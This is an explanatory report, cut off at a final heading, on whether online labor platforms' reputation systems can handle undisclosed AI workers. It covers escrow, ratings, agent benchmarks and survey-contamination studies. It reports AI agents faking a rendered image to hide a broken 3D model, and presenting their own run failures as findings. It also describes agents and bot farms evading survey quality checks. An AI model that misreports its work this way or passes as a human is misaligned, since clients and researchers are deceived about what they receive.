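# Can the reputation systems of online labor platforms cope with undisclosed AI workers?

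## How do online labor platforms decide whom to trust, and what is an undisclosed AI worker?

An online labor platform is a website where clients hire people for work delivered over the internet. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, a worker wins a whole project with a proposal or sells a service from a listing. Microtask platforms split work into small paid tasks, such as labeling images or answering surveys, and distribute them among many workers. Prolific, which mostly serves researchers, is one example. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where much of the research on paid online work took place, was another. It closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

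Clients and workers are usually strangers, often in different countries, and the sums are mostly too small to justify a lawsuit. So platforms use ratings, identity checks, payments held until delivery, and quality tests to establish trust. All of these rest on the assumption that each account belongs to one person, who does the work. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, put that assumption in doubt. An undisclosed AI worker is an account for which an AI agent does all or most of the work while the client is led to believe that a person does it.

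### One job on a freelance platform

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) describes how clients hire workers on Freelancer.com. A client posts a job with a minimum budget, and workers respond with bids. Each bid consists of a price and a written proposal, which, like a cover letter, should show that the worker has read the job post and is suited to the work. The platform limits how many bids a worker can make. In 2023 a free member could make six a month and a member paying $8.95 could make a hundred, so workers had at least some reason to be selective. Even so, the average job in the two categories that Cui and colleagues studied, PHP programming and internet marketing, drew about 51 bids. The client could not see which proposals a machine had written, although Freelancer.com itself had begun to offer some members a tool for writing them.

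Few clients will read fifty proposals with equal care, so the order of the proposals matters a lot. Freelancer.com sorts them with an algorithm that draws on a reputation score, which reflects how many reviews a worker has and how good they are. A high ranking should therefore mean that earlier clients were satisfied. Upwork's equivalent is the Job Success Score, which it computes from public and private feedback, how past contracts ended, disputes and lasting client relationships. Upwork says that its top freelancers typically score 90 percent or higher. An account's record consists of its score, reviews, completed jobs and badges. The client may also talk privately with a few bidders before hiring one, which is a chance to find out whether the worker understands the job.

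In escrow, a third party holds the client's payment until the client accepts the work. Upwork, which now calls it "project funds", has the client deposit the money for a milestone (an agreed stage of the job) before work on it begins. The deposit shows the worker that the client can pay, and it lets the client see the work before the money is released. But according to Upwork's *Why was money released without my approval*, the client has only 14 days to pay in full, pay in part or request changes, and Upwork treats silence as approval. For 30 days after the release, Upwork will mediate but can't enforce a refund. After that, the client can still request one, up to 180 days, but the freelancer decides. A manufacturer who learns in the third month that no translator worked on its manual can therefore get a refund through this procedure only if the freelancer agrees.

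Last, the two sides rate each other. On Upwork, each has 14 days to do so, and according to Upwork's *Leave feedback for your freelancer*, neither sees the other's feedback until both have submitted it or the time has run out. This should make the ratings honest, since neither side can retaliate for a bad review with one of its own. The rating goes into the worker's record, which affects who appears at the top of the list for the next job.

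### One batch on a microtask platform

Suppose the same manufacturer wants 2,000 customer comments labeled as complaints or not, for a few cents each. Interviewing the workers would cost more than the labeling itself, so the checks have to run in bulk, and most are statistical.

A qualification is a condition that a worker must meet before getting access to tasks, such as passing a short language test. It is meant to show that the worker is fit for that kind of task. Qualifications can also record consent. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) required clients whose tasks might contain adult content to restrict them to workers who had agreed to see it. Clients can also screen workers by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted. A worker with 1,000 submissions and 30 rejections has a rate of 97 percent, and a client might admit only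 workers above 95 percent. The approval rate serves the same purpose as star ratings on a freelance platform and has a similar weakness, because a spotless record on either kind of platform can include work that nobody looked at closely. MTurk, for example, automatically approved any work that a client had neither approved nor rejected within 30 days.

Test questions, also called gold questions, measure accuracy on the batch itself. The client labels some comments in advance and mixes them in with the rest. Someone who picks randomly between two labels will get ten such comments all right about once in a thousand attempts, so a few test questions can expose careless work. To reduce the remaining errors, the client uses redundancy, giving each comment to several workers and taking the majority answer. When each of three workers is right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90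 percent of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent.

Surveys need something else, because an opinion has no right answer to test against. Researchers use attention checks, simple items such as an instruction to tick a particular box, which someone who isn't reading will miss. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* says these checks were designed for inattentive humans. Prolific also uses an outside tool to check every participant's ID, which should establish that each one is a real person with only one account.

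### What a record can establish

A reputation system uses the same star ratings for two purposes, selection and deterrence. Ratings help clients select workers because clients can't see who is skilled, and past results help predict future ones. Ratings also deter workers from cutting corners. A translator who could save $150 worth of effort by skipping the final read-through will still do the read-through if a bad review would cost more than $150 in later jobs. Economists call the problem behind selection hidden information and the problem behind deterrence hidden action.

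Selection and deterrence can fail independently. Suppose a translator with 200 good reviews plans to leave the platform next week. Clients can still learn from the reviews that this person can translate, but the reviews no longer give the translator a reason to take care. A newcomer has good reason to behave well, but no reviews for clients to judge by. Unlike selection, deterrence also requires that somebody notices bad work and that whoever controls the account wants to keep it.

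Neither job involves finding out whether a person did the work. A five-star rating for the manual means that the client liked it. If an agent produced it and the German is good, the rating is accurate about quality but doesn't show who or what did the work. Identity checks don't show this either, because they only establish who holds the account.

Even before AI agents came along, platforms tolerated account holders having other people do their work, and sometimes their rules explicitly allowed it. Upwork has permitted subcontracting on fixed-price contracts, but on hourly contracts only when an agency provides the service. Prolific lets participants appoint a substitute to complete a study through their account. The substitute must be an adult who would give the same answers to the account's demographic questions, and Prolific's support team must approve each case. Until recently, nobody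 had to ask whether the substitute was a person.

### Four cases

"AI on a labor platform" covers very different situations, the mildest of which is a person using AI tools. Our translator has a model draft the manual and then corrects the draft line by line. Even if the client is never told, a person is still doing the job, so the account is not an undisclosed AI worker. But the boundary is vague. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers and clients, and found that the two groups disagreed about which uses of AI were minor and which were major. Clients uniformly treated coming up with ideas as a major task, while many workers considered it minor if the AI only helped with early brainstorming.

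In delegation, a real person with a real account hands the whole job to an agent. *Who Answered This Survey?*, a 2026 essay on opinion research, describes a hypothetical store manager who comes home tired and opens a survey that pays $2.50. He clicks through the first questions, reaches one that requires a written answer, and has the agent in his browser finish the rest. His identity is genuine and he has only one account. A freelancer who forwards every brief to an agent and every result to the client is doing the same thing for higher pay.

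An operator, the person or group that runs one or more AI workers and collects the pay, may also have many accounts. Each account needs a persona, meaning the name, photograph, history and manner that it presents as a person. The operator can invent personas or borrow them, for instance through account rental, where a verified person lets someone else work through their account. A Sybil attack is when one party runs many accounts that pass as independent people. The essay gives the example of a bot farm with a hundred survey accounts. A human takes the survey once while software records the pauses and mouse movements, and the software then replays them with small variations for all the other accounts. According to the essay, a person checking the data might well flag the store manager and miss the bot farm.

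The remaining possibility is an agent with no human operator. A pure example is hard to construct, because somebody wrote the software and the account that receives the pay is normally in somebody's name. An agent that keeps bidding for jobs after its owner has lost track of it would come close. The client would have nobody to complain to, and suspending the account would punish no one.

Delegation, many-account operators and ownerless agents all produce undisclosed AI workers if the client is led to think a person is doing the work, but they need different remedies. Prolific, for example, already runs one check for agents that answer by themselves and another for people who get their text from a chatbot.

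### What the rules say

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) had the strictest and simplest rule. Workers could use scripts to find tasks faster, but not to answer them. MTurk explained that if a bot completes the task, "then it's not human intelligence". The penalty was suspension or termination of the account, and possibly the loss of its unpaid earnings.

Prolific's rule is nearly as strict. Its *Can I use AI assistance tools in my submission?* forbids AI tools unless the researcher asks for them, because the data must be "genuinely yours", and its *Submission guidelines* repeat the ban. Enforcement is less strict. Prolific suggests ways to design studies that discourage AI use, and says the results can help researchers decide which participants to exclude from the analysis, but they aren't in themselves a reason to reject anyone. A researcher may therefore discard an answer as probably machine-made,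 and the participant's record may not suffer.

Freelance platforms want their workers to use AI, and their rules focus on honesty and effort. Fiverr permits AI in every category of service, provided that it supports the freelancer's own skill and doesn't replace it. Freelancers don't have to list their tools. A client who wants no AI must say so before the order or right at its start, and the freelancer must then respect that and explain how the work will proceed. Fiverr's *Community Standards* separately prohibit fake accounts and the use of AI-generated imposters to mislead. On paper, these rules prohibit both full delegation to AI and invented personas. But Fiverr describes its process for AI disputes as starting when somebody raises a concern after delivery, which a satisfied client has no reason to do. If Fiverr finds deception about how the work was produced, it can cancel the order,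 refund the client and permanently suspend the freelancer.

Upwork moved more slowly. In March 2023, a freelancer asked on the company's forum where it stood on ChatGPT. The next month, Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) recommended that clients and freelancers discuss their tools and expectations. According to Hwang and colleagues, the forum argument lasted nearly a year, until Upwork closed the thread, and there was still no formal platform-wide guideline when they wrote their paper in 2025. Terms that took effect on September 10, 2025 partly filled this gap. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, they allow generative AI but forbid workers to pass off its output as their own original work, especially where the contract excludes AI. An Upwork help text also tells freelancers to disclose AI use to clients, though it reads more like encouragement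 than a contractual condition. For agents that users connect through an official test program, ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026) records stricter terms, which require a label on anything the agent writes to others and make the user responsible for everything it does.

### Does good work by a hidden AI harm the client?

There is a reasonable case that disclosure doesn't matter for the translated manual. The manufacturer is buying a text, and if the terminology is right and the safety instructions are clear, a German customer gains nothing from knowing who or what wrote it. Fiverr leans toward this view. It judges disputes mainly on the service and the quality of the delivery, by the same standards whether or not AI was used. Many clients also seem comfortable with workers using AI. In the survey of 145 clients by Hwang and colleagues, 81 percent encouraged AI in some capacity,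 39 percent wanted workers to use it as much as possible, and 14 percent discouraged it altogether. One freelancer compared it to using Microsoft Office at work.

The opposing argument is that a client pays for more than the text. A manufacturer who can't read German relies on a competent person having read the text, which matters most for errors the manufacturer will never see. A client who knew that an agent would do the whole job might also have run the agent directly and paid far less. Confidentiality may matter too, because the manual may describe an unreleased product. In 2023, Upwork already suggested clarifying whether a privacy agreement discourages sharing project details with a generative AI platform.

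The survey gives this side some support. Only 5 percent of clients wanted AI to automate the work entirely. While 26 percent of clients expected workers to volunteer that they had used AI, only 9 percent of workers said they would. Much of this silence is probably not meant to deceive, since nearly two thirds of workers believed that clients could usually tell. Clients rated their own ability to tell at 3.1 on a five-point scale. These answers mostly concern people who work with AI tools, so they are indirect evidence about accounts run by an AI agent. Still, a client who is happy for a translator to use AI has not agreed to let AI replace the translator. For a job like this, the harm seems real but variable, and a lower price and an honest label would remove most of it.

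Opinion surveys are different because a researcher who pays 500 people to name the country's most important problem wants to know what those people think. An agent's answer is worthless for that purpose, and good writing, if anything, makes it worse by hiding that an agent wrote it. *Who Answered This Survey?* argues that two or three clumsy words of the respondent's own are worth more than a polished paragraph from a model. It also cites research in which models answered from demographic profiles and their answers varied too little to stand in for real ones.

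The same essay also makes the best argument for the opposite view. Polling survived the moves from the doorstep to the telephone and then to the web, though each new method looked like a poor substitute at first. Perhaps people will one day send agents to report their views, and the agents' answers will count as their own. The essay concedes that nobody yet knows whether an agent can mirror a particular person reliably. Even if one could, that would justify only delegation by real respondents, and there are none behind the bot farm's hundred accounts.

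### What it would mean to cope

Coping can't mean keeping AI out, since Upwork and Fiverr have no wish to. A platform copes with undisclosed AI workers if four things remain true:

1. Clients can still find good work, because the record and the other signals separate good accounts from bad ones.
2. Cheating still costs the cheat more than it brings in.
3. Every account leads to someone who can be held accountable for what it does.
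4. Tasks that need a human get one.

The first two are the long-standing functions of selection and deterrence. The third matters most when something has gone wrong and the escrow money is already gone. The fourth is the only one that depends on who did the work, and it applies only to some tasks. A platform can pass one test and fail another on the same job. An excellent hidden agent with a verified owner would give the manufacturer a sound manual and someone to complain to, but if the same account answered a survey, it would add a response from a person who doesn't exist.

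## Can AI agents do enough of the work to earn good ratings?

An undisclosed AI worker can build a good record only if clients like its work. On microtask platforms this isn't much of an obstacle, since agents already outperform people on some survey tasks. Whole freelance projects are much harder. The best evidence on these is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to a professional standard, and by July 2026 the best rate had reached 15.8 percent. At that rate, an agent that took jobs at random would fail at about five out of six. But operators choose which jobs to bid for, and a selective one could do far better.

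### The Remote Labor Index

Most of the projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. These freelancers had done 89 previous jobs on average. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

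Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that the professional delivered. The agent gets the brief and the files and must produce a finished result. Three human evaluators then judge, by majority vote, whether the result fulfills the brief at least as well as the professional's work and whether a reasonable client would accept it. An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, and the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which it passes.

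Six agents took part in the first round, with success rates from 0.8 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5 percent for an agent called Manus. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 percent, so its successes were mostly on cheaper jobs.

In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates for three newer models: 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from a better setup, which an operator could also arrange. Each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticized its drafts as a demanding client would. Fable 5 still led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in late July. Anthropic and OpenAI have released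 stronger models since then, so today's best rate is probably higher.

It is unclear how an automation rate translates into ratings. The index may understate how often clients would be satisfied, because a real client has no professional version to compare the work with, and the other bidders on a $50 job may be less skilled than the freelancers in the test. But Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that require interacting with the client or working in a team, which are probably harder for an agent to fake. Clients may also accept adequate work without giving it five stars. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65 percent of tasks, but their chance of reaching a 9 never exceeded 50 percent.

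### Which jobs succeed

In the first round, agents did best at audio work, image generation, report writing and collecting data from websites. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated vocals from accompaniment, and designed logos and advertisements. They could also code simple interactive charts. The failures were often crude. Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7 percent and corrupted files in 17.6 percent. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Many failures happened because agents could not check their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking requires looking at the result or trying it out.

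Newer models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so clients may miss them when rating the work. One project called for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and then faked the picture with an image generator. A client who looked only at the picture might have left a good rating before anyone opened the model.

Whether an agent can do a job depends more on the kind of work than on how long it takes a person, so an operator can't find the easy jobs simply by picking short ones. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as jobs took humans longer. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person, but agents still fail at it, while some digital art and coding jobs that take a person hours take an agent minutes. The translated manual from the previous section is a text job, which puts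 it closer to the agents' strengths than the bathroom job.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They still counted this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding. A client without the expertise to spot that error might have been impressed.

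The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, while Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, and contractors are a more relevant comparison than employees for a freelance platform.

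### How much does choosing the jobs help?

Suppose a platform lists 1,000 jobs and an agent can do 160 of them, roughly the rate that Fable 5 achieved. The operator or the agent reads each job post and decides whether to bid. Suppose the agent ends up bidding on 112 of the jobs it can do (70 percent) and 42 of the 840 it can't (5 percent). For simplicity, assume that it wins every bid. It then takes 154 jobs and succeeds at 112, or 73 percent. If it bid on only 1 percent of the jobs it can't do, its success rate would be 93 percent.

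In general, if the agent can do a share p of all jobs, and accepts a share r of those and a share f of the rest, its success rate on accepted jobs is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). The values of r and f here are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of how well operators choose jobs. The table also shows what the agent would cost per successful job if every attempt used the full $150 that the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 for each project. Most attempts should cost less, because the Center set the budget high enough that few projects would reach it.

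| Unsuitable jobs wrongly accepted | Jobs taken | Successes | Success rate | Maximum agent cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no selection) | 1,000 | 160 | 16% | $938 |
| 12% | 213 | 112 | 53% | $285 |
| 5% | 154 | 112 | 73% | $206 |
| 1% | 120 | 112 | 93% | $161 |

Avoiding unsuitable jobs matters much more to an operator's success rate than finding every suitable one. An operator that recognized 70 percent of suitable jobs and wrongly accepted 5 percent of the others would succeed on 73 percent of the jobs it took. Recognizing every suitable job would raise that only to 79 percent. To reach 90 percent while still recognizing 70 percent of suitable jobs, the operator would have to wrongly accept no more than about 1.5 percent of the others. It can be this cautious without hurting its record, because jobs it never bid on don't appear there.

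The Center for AI Safety's attempt to automate its grading suggests that agents can't yet keep the share of failed projects they approve down to 1 percent without human help. Its AI judge opened both the agent's files and the professional's, and approved 18.8 percent of the projects by Opus 4.8. Human evaluators approved only 8.3 percent. Even if the judge approved every real success, it must also have approved at least 11 percent of the failures. For GPT-5.5 the same calculation gives at least 12 percent, which is why the table includes that row. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An operator who leaves all the choosing and checking to agents may therefore have a success rate closer to 50 percent than to 90.

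But an operator can select in other ways. It could offer only logos and sound effects, and drop any kind of job that draws complaints. It could also pay a person to check each result before delivery. The index's evaluators needed only 11 minutes for this, though they had a professional's version to compare. If the check finds a failure, the client has already hired the account, so the operator has to repair the work or give a refund, and Upwork's score takes account of how contracts end. Still, an operator with a narrow specialty and a quick human check could plausibly earn good ratings with the agents of mid-2026.

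### Will clients still pay for these jobs?

Clients can use the same agents. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Anyone selling it such charts, whether a human freelancer or a hidden AI worker, would have lost this customer. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which studies firms that replaced labor with AI, puts the cost advantage at 20 to 25 times. In a survey by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

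If clients bring the easy jobs in-house, small contracts should decline first, as they have. On its earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Upwork's management said AI was reducing client activity on contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of data from freelance platforms. At least half the projects in the Remote Labor Index fall in that range. Huxiu also cites the data firm Vollna, which found that Upwork postings fell in 2025 by 32 percent for writing and 20 percent for translation. On Fiverr, active buyers fell by 21.9 percent in a year, while clients with projects of $1,000 or more rose by 13 percent.

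AI may not explain all of this. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) gives a smaller drop in demand, about 7 percent, in the Upwork categories most exposed to language models. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* describes the substitution as "real, but limited and transitional", though Upwork has an obvious reason to say so because it earns its money from freelance contracts.

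Larger projects that combine several tasks give an agent more chances to run into one it can't handle. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, describes clients asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports the study's finding that fixed budgets for AI-related postings were about 52 percent higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours. These are correlations, and an AI-related job isn't necessarily one that an agent can do.

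This trend leaves a hidden AI worker with fewer suitable jobs and a lower success rate. In the example of 1,000 jobs, if clients take half of the 160 suitable ones in-house, the operator finds 56 suitable jobs instead of 112 but still wrongly accepts 42 unsuitable ones. Its success rate falls from 73 to 57 percent. For a more careful operator, who wrongly accepts 1 percent of unsuitable jobs, the rate falls only from 93 to 87 percent. Better models have the opposite effect because they make more jobs suitable, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

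The jobs that remain may also be harder than they look. Upwork research reported by Huxiu shows that postings for people to repair or finish AI output rose by 70 percent in a year. Some of these clients have already tried an agent and were dissatisfied with the result, so another agent is a risky choice for them. Better targets for an operator are clients who don't know what agents can do, or who don't want to spend time instructing one and checking its work. There should still be plenty of these clients, since four out of five translation postings remain even after a 20 percent fall.

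The shrinking market may be harder on new accounts than on established ones. Beginners have traditionally earned their first reviews on small, simple jobs, and entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 percent for the whole market. An operator with a new account has to compete with human newcomers for these jobs, but one that takes over an established account can skip that stage.

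## How common are undisclosed AI workers today?

The best measurements come from paid surveys, where many participants paste in text from a chatbot but AI agents seem to run only a small share of the accounts. A 2026 comparison of ten platforms found signs of automation in 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most about 1 percent on every other platform. None of these studies covers freelance platforms, so their figures may not hold for Upwork or Fiverr.

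An AI agent that reads a survey and fills in the answers itself is an undisclosed AI worker if the client thinks a person is answering, whether or not the agent has its own account. A person who pastes in chatbot text usually isn't one, because they still click through the multiple-choice questions and decide what to submit, though someone who has a chatbot write every answer comes close. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an agent that completed a survey and evaded the usual quality checks, which set off much of the current debate. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than holding an account. An agent with its own account needs a believable history and has to pass the platform's checks in study after study, whereas Westwood's only had to finish the survey he gave it.

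### Pasting in chatbot text

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues had MTurk workers summarize texts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers used a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) cite this estimate but point out that summarizing isn't typical of survey research. They wrote a more typical survey about drones and privacy, with multiple-choice and open questions. In July and August 2025, they recruited 250 people in the United States, 150 through Prolific and 100 through MTurk, and split them into five groups.

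Two of these groups, one on Prolific and one on MTurk, took the same five-minute survey for $1.25. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or said they had used AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8 percent) and 41 of 49 on MTurk (83.7 percent). With so few people, the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2 to 19 percent, but chance can't explain such a large gap between the platforms. In the other two Prolific groups, one given a longer survey and the other asked not to use AI, they flagged only one more person out of 100.

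A flag means a person probably had help with at least one written answer. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether that help was a complete answer or a grammar correction. They could also have missed people who sent the chatbot a screenshot and used its text only once or twice.

Other studies of Prolific give much higher figures, partly because they measure different things. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users reported using language models in some of their survey work, which is a broader measure than use in a particular survey. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 percent of Prolific participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. But people also copy words to look them up. Of the 199 people who could copy and paste in Xu and Malkin's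 survey, 31 percent did so at least once, and only 23 percent were flagged.

Self-reports can also be too low. All 150 Prolific participants told Xu and Malkin that they hadn't used AI, including the five whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Xu and Malkin had promised in the question that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. On MTurk, 19 of the 49 people in the first group said they had used AI.

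In the MTurk group, 40.8 percent of participants had an internet address whose first three numbers, out of four, matched another participant's. Nobody on Prolific did. This could mean that a few operators controlled many accounts, although people who share a network or use the same service to hide their location can also have matching addresses. If some operators did control several accounts, the study counted them more than once, and the share of people could differ from the 84 percent of accounts.

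### Why good records didn't keep AI out

Everyone in the study had an approval rate above 98 percent, and the MTurk workers also had at least 100 accepted tasks. A client who used this filter on MTurk in the summer of 2025 would still have hired a group in which about five in six people seemed to be using AI. The share was far lower on Prolific with the same approval filter, so the difference must come from something else, such as who joins each platform and how the platform checks them.

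The filter didn't guarantee careful work either. After reading an explanatory paragraph, 67.4 percent of the flagged participants answered a comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9 percent of the others. Xu and Malkin found that every chatbot they tried answered it correctly, so they suspect that people used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the multiple-choice ones themselves without paying attention. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the platforms rather than an effect of AI use.

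Results from another MTurk group support that suspicion. Xu and Malkin gave 51 workers a version of the survey that blocked copying and pasting. They estimate that at least 27.5 percent may have used AI anyway. In addition, 29.4 percent of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policies. These workers, too, had approval rates above 98 percent.

An approval rate falls only when a client rejects work, and clients often don't reject work even when they notice AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed AI use. Only 38.6 percent of the 44 had rejected the submissions. More than half had excluded the data from their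 analysis, which by itself doesn't affect a worker's record, and 29.5 percent had taken no action against the worker. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI. This was fair to anyone they might have wrongly flagged, but it probably also left AI users' records intact.

The figure of 44 out of 100 counts researchers who had seen AI use, so it doesn't measure how many workers use AI. It also depends on whether the researchers noticed. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60 percent had seen AI use, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. Some of the researchers' clues were doubtful. Nearly two thirds of the 44 mentioned unusually fast completion, but the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the others. Their median was about 10 minutes compared with 6, though the difference was not statistically significant.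 Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Agents that run the account

Xu and Malkin found no sign of browser agents, which can open a survey and complete it by themselves. But these agents weren't widely available when Xu and Malkin collected their data. Perplexity, for instance, released its Comet browser to the public only in October 2025. Later studies are more informative about agents.

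The largest of these is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms and checked each response with a detector that Prolific had developed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers and about 16 percent of 400 from MTurk. The article gives the number of sources as 13 companies instead of 10 platforms.

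Even the flagged responses probably didn't come from modern agents. Gordon described them as low in consistency, comprehension and honesty. When his team had AI chatbots take the same survey, the chatbots beat humans on nearly all measures and did far better than the flagged responses. The team concluded that it had mostly caught simple scripted bots, which have filled in surveys badly for decades. This is convincing for the responses that were caught. However, the study would have counted any agent that got past the detector as human, and we can't infer how many did from the poor quality of the responses it caught.

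So a lot depends on the detector and whether outsiders can trust it. In a trial, it made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI agents and 124 completed by humans, but Prolific ran the trial, funded the study and has not released the detector. Two authors, including Gordon, work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The others are academics who told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate. He objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and that nobody outside the company could verify the claims.

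In *The AI agent debate in online research*, a May 2026 letter to customers, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), cited the study as evidence that the threat seemed "more hypothetical than empirical" for now. The letter also advertised a guarantee under which Prolific pays back twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected. The guarantee gives the company a reason to keep agents out, but also a reason not to find them. More generally, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the field, points out that nobody independent has tested platforms' defenses against people trying to beat them.

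Westwood's side also has a transparency problem. Rothschild and colleagues, who include Gordon and the former Prolific adviser, complain that Westwood did not publish his agent's code. They also say that a follow-up audit by Westwood and Frederick, which reported substantial AI contamination on one platform, left out the survey questions and the method of analysis. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* rejected their letter. In an opinion piece, *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. That test would be useful, especially if a third party oversaw it.

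### An independent check

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, give stronger evidence because they published their data and materials and tested verified humans. They had 211 people take a survey in person and kept the five tests for detecting AI that humans rarely failed and simple commercial agents often failed. They then gave the same survey to respondents on seven online platforms. The typing test, which looks for unnatural typing and pasting, was the most effective.

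| Source of responses | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

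The in-person group's failure rate can be used to correct for false alarms. If a share f of humans fail and all agents do, and a share o of the whole sample fails, then agents make up (o − f) / (1 − f) of the sample. With f at 2.4 percent, this gives about 4 percent for Prolific and 40 percent for MTurk. Both estimates assume that all failures above the in-person rate come from agents. But people at home had more opportunity to paste text or look up an answer, and either could make a human fail. This may be why the MTurk figure is so much higher than the 11 to 16 percent that Gordon and colleagues found with a detector aimed at automation. For Prolific, the difference from the in-person group was small enough to be due to chance.

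Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) overstate these results in a commentary in the same journal, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*. They write that the study confirmed "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms", at rates from 6 to 41 percent. Those rates are the shares of responses that failed a test, and some of those responses came from humans.

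CloudResearch, which runs one of the platforms in the table, reports far fewer agents. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson says the company has detected fully autonomous agents trying to complete surveys, after reporting in an earlier post that it had found none. They account for less than 0.1 percent of traffic. Most were easy to catch, though a handful were sophisticated and probably expensive. This is a company's account of its own defenses, and it covers only the agents it detected. Still, the gap between this figure and the 10.8 percent who failed a test on CloudResearch Connect shows how much estimates depend on what is counted. Robinson leaves out people who use AI to help with their answers, while the tests by Zhang and colleagues may catch some of them.

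Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many agents go undetected, mainly because of the cost. They commissioned an expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the final version was never caught. But it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so an operator would lose more than $5 per survey. It also took 22.5 minutes, while humans took about 8. This argument holds for now, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that the cost of running agents has been falling rapidly.

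### When suspected bots turn out to be people

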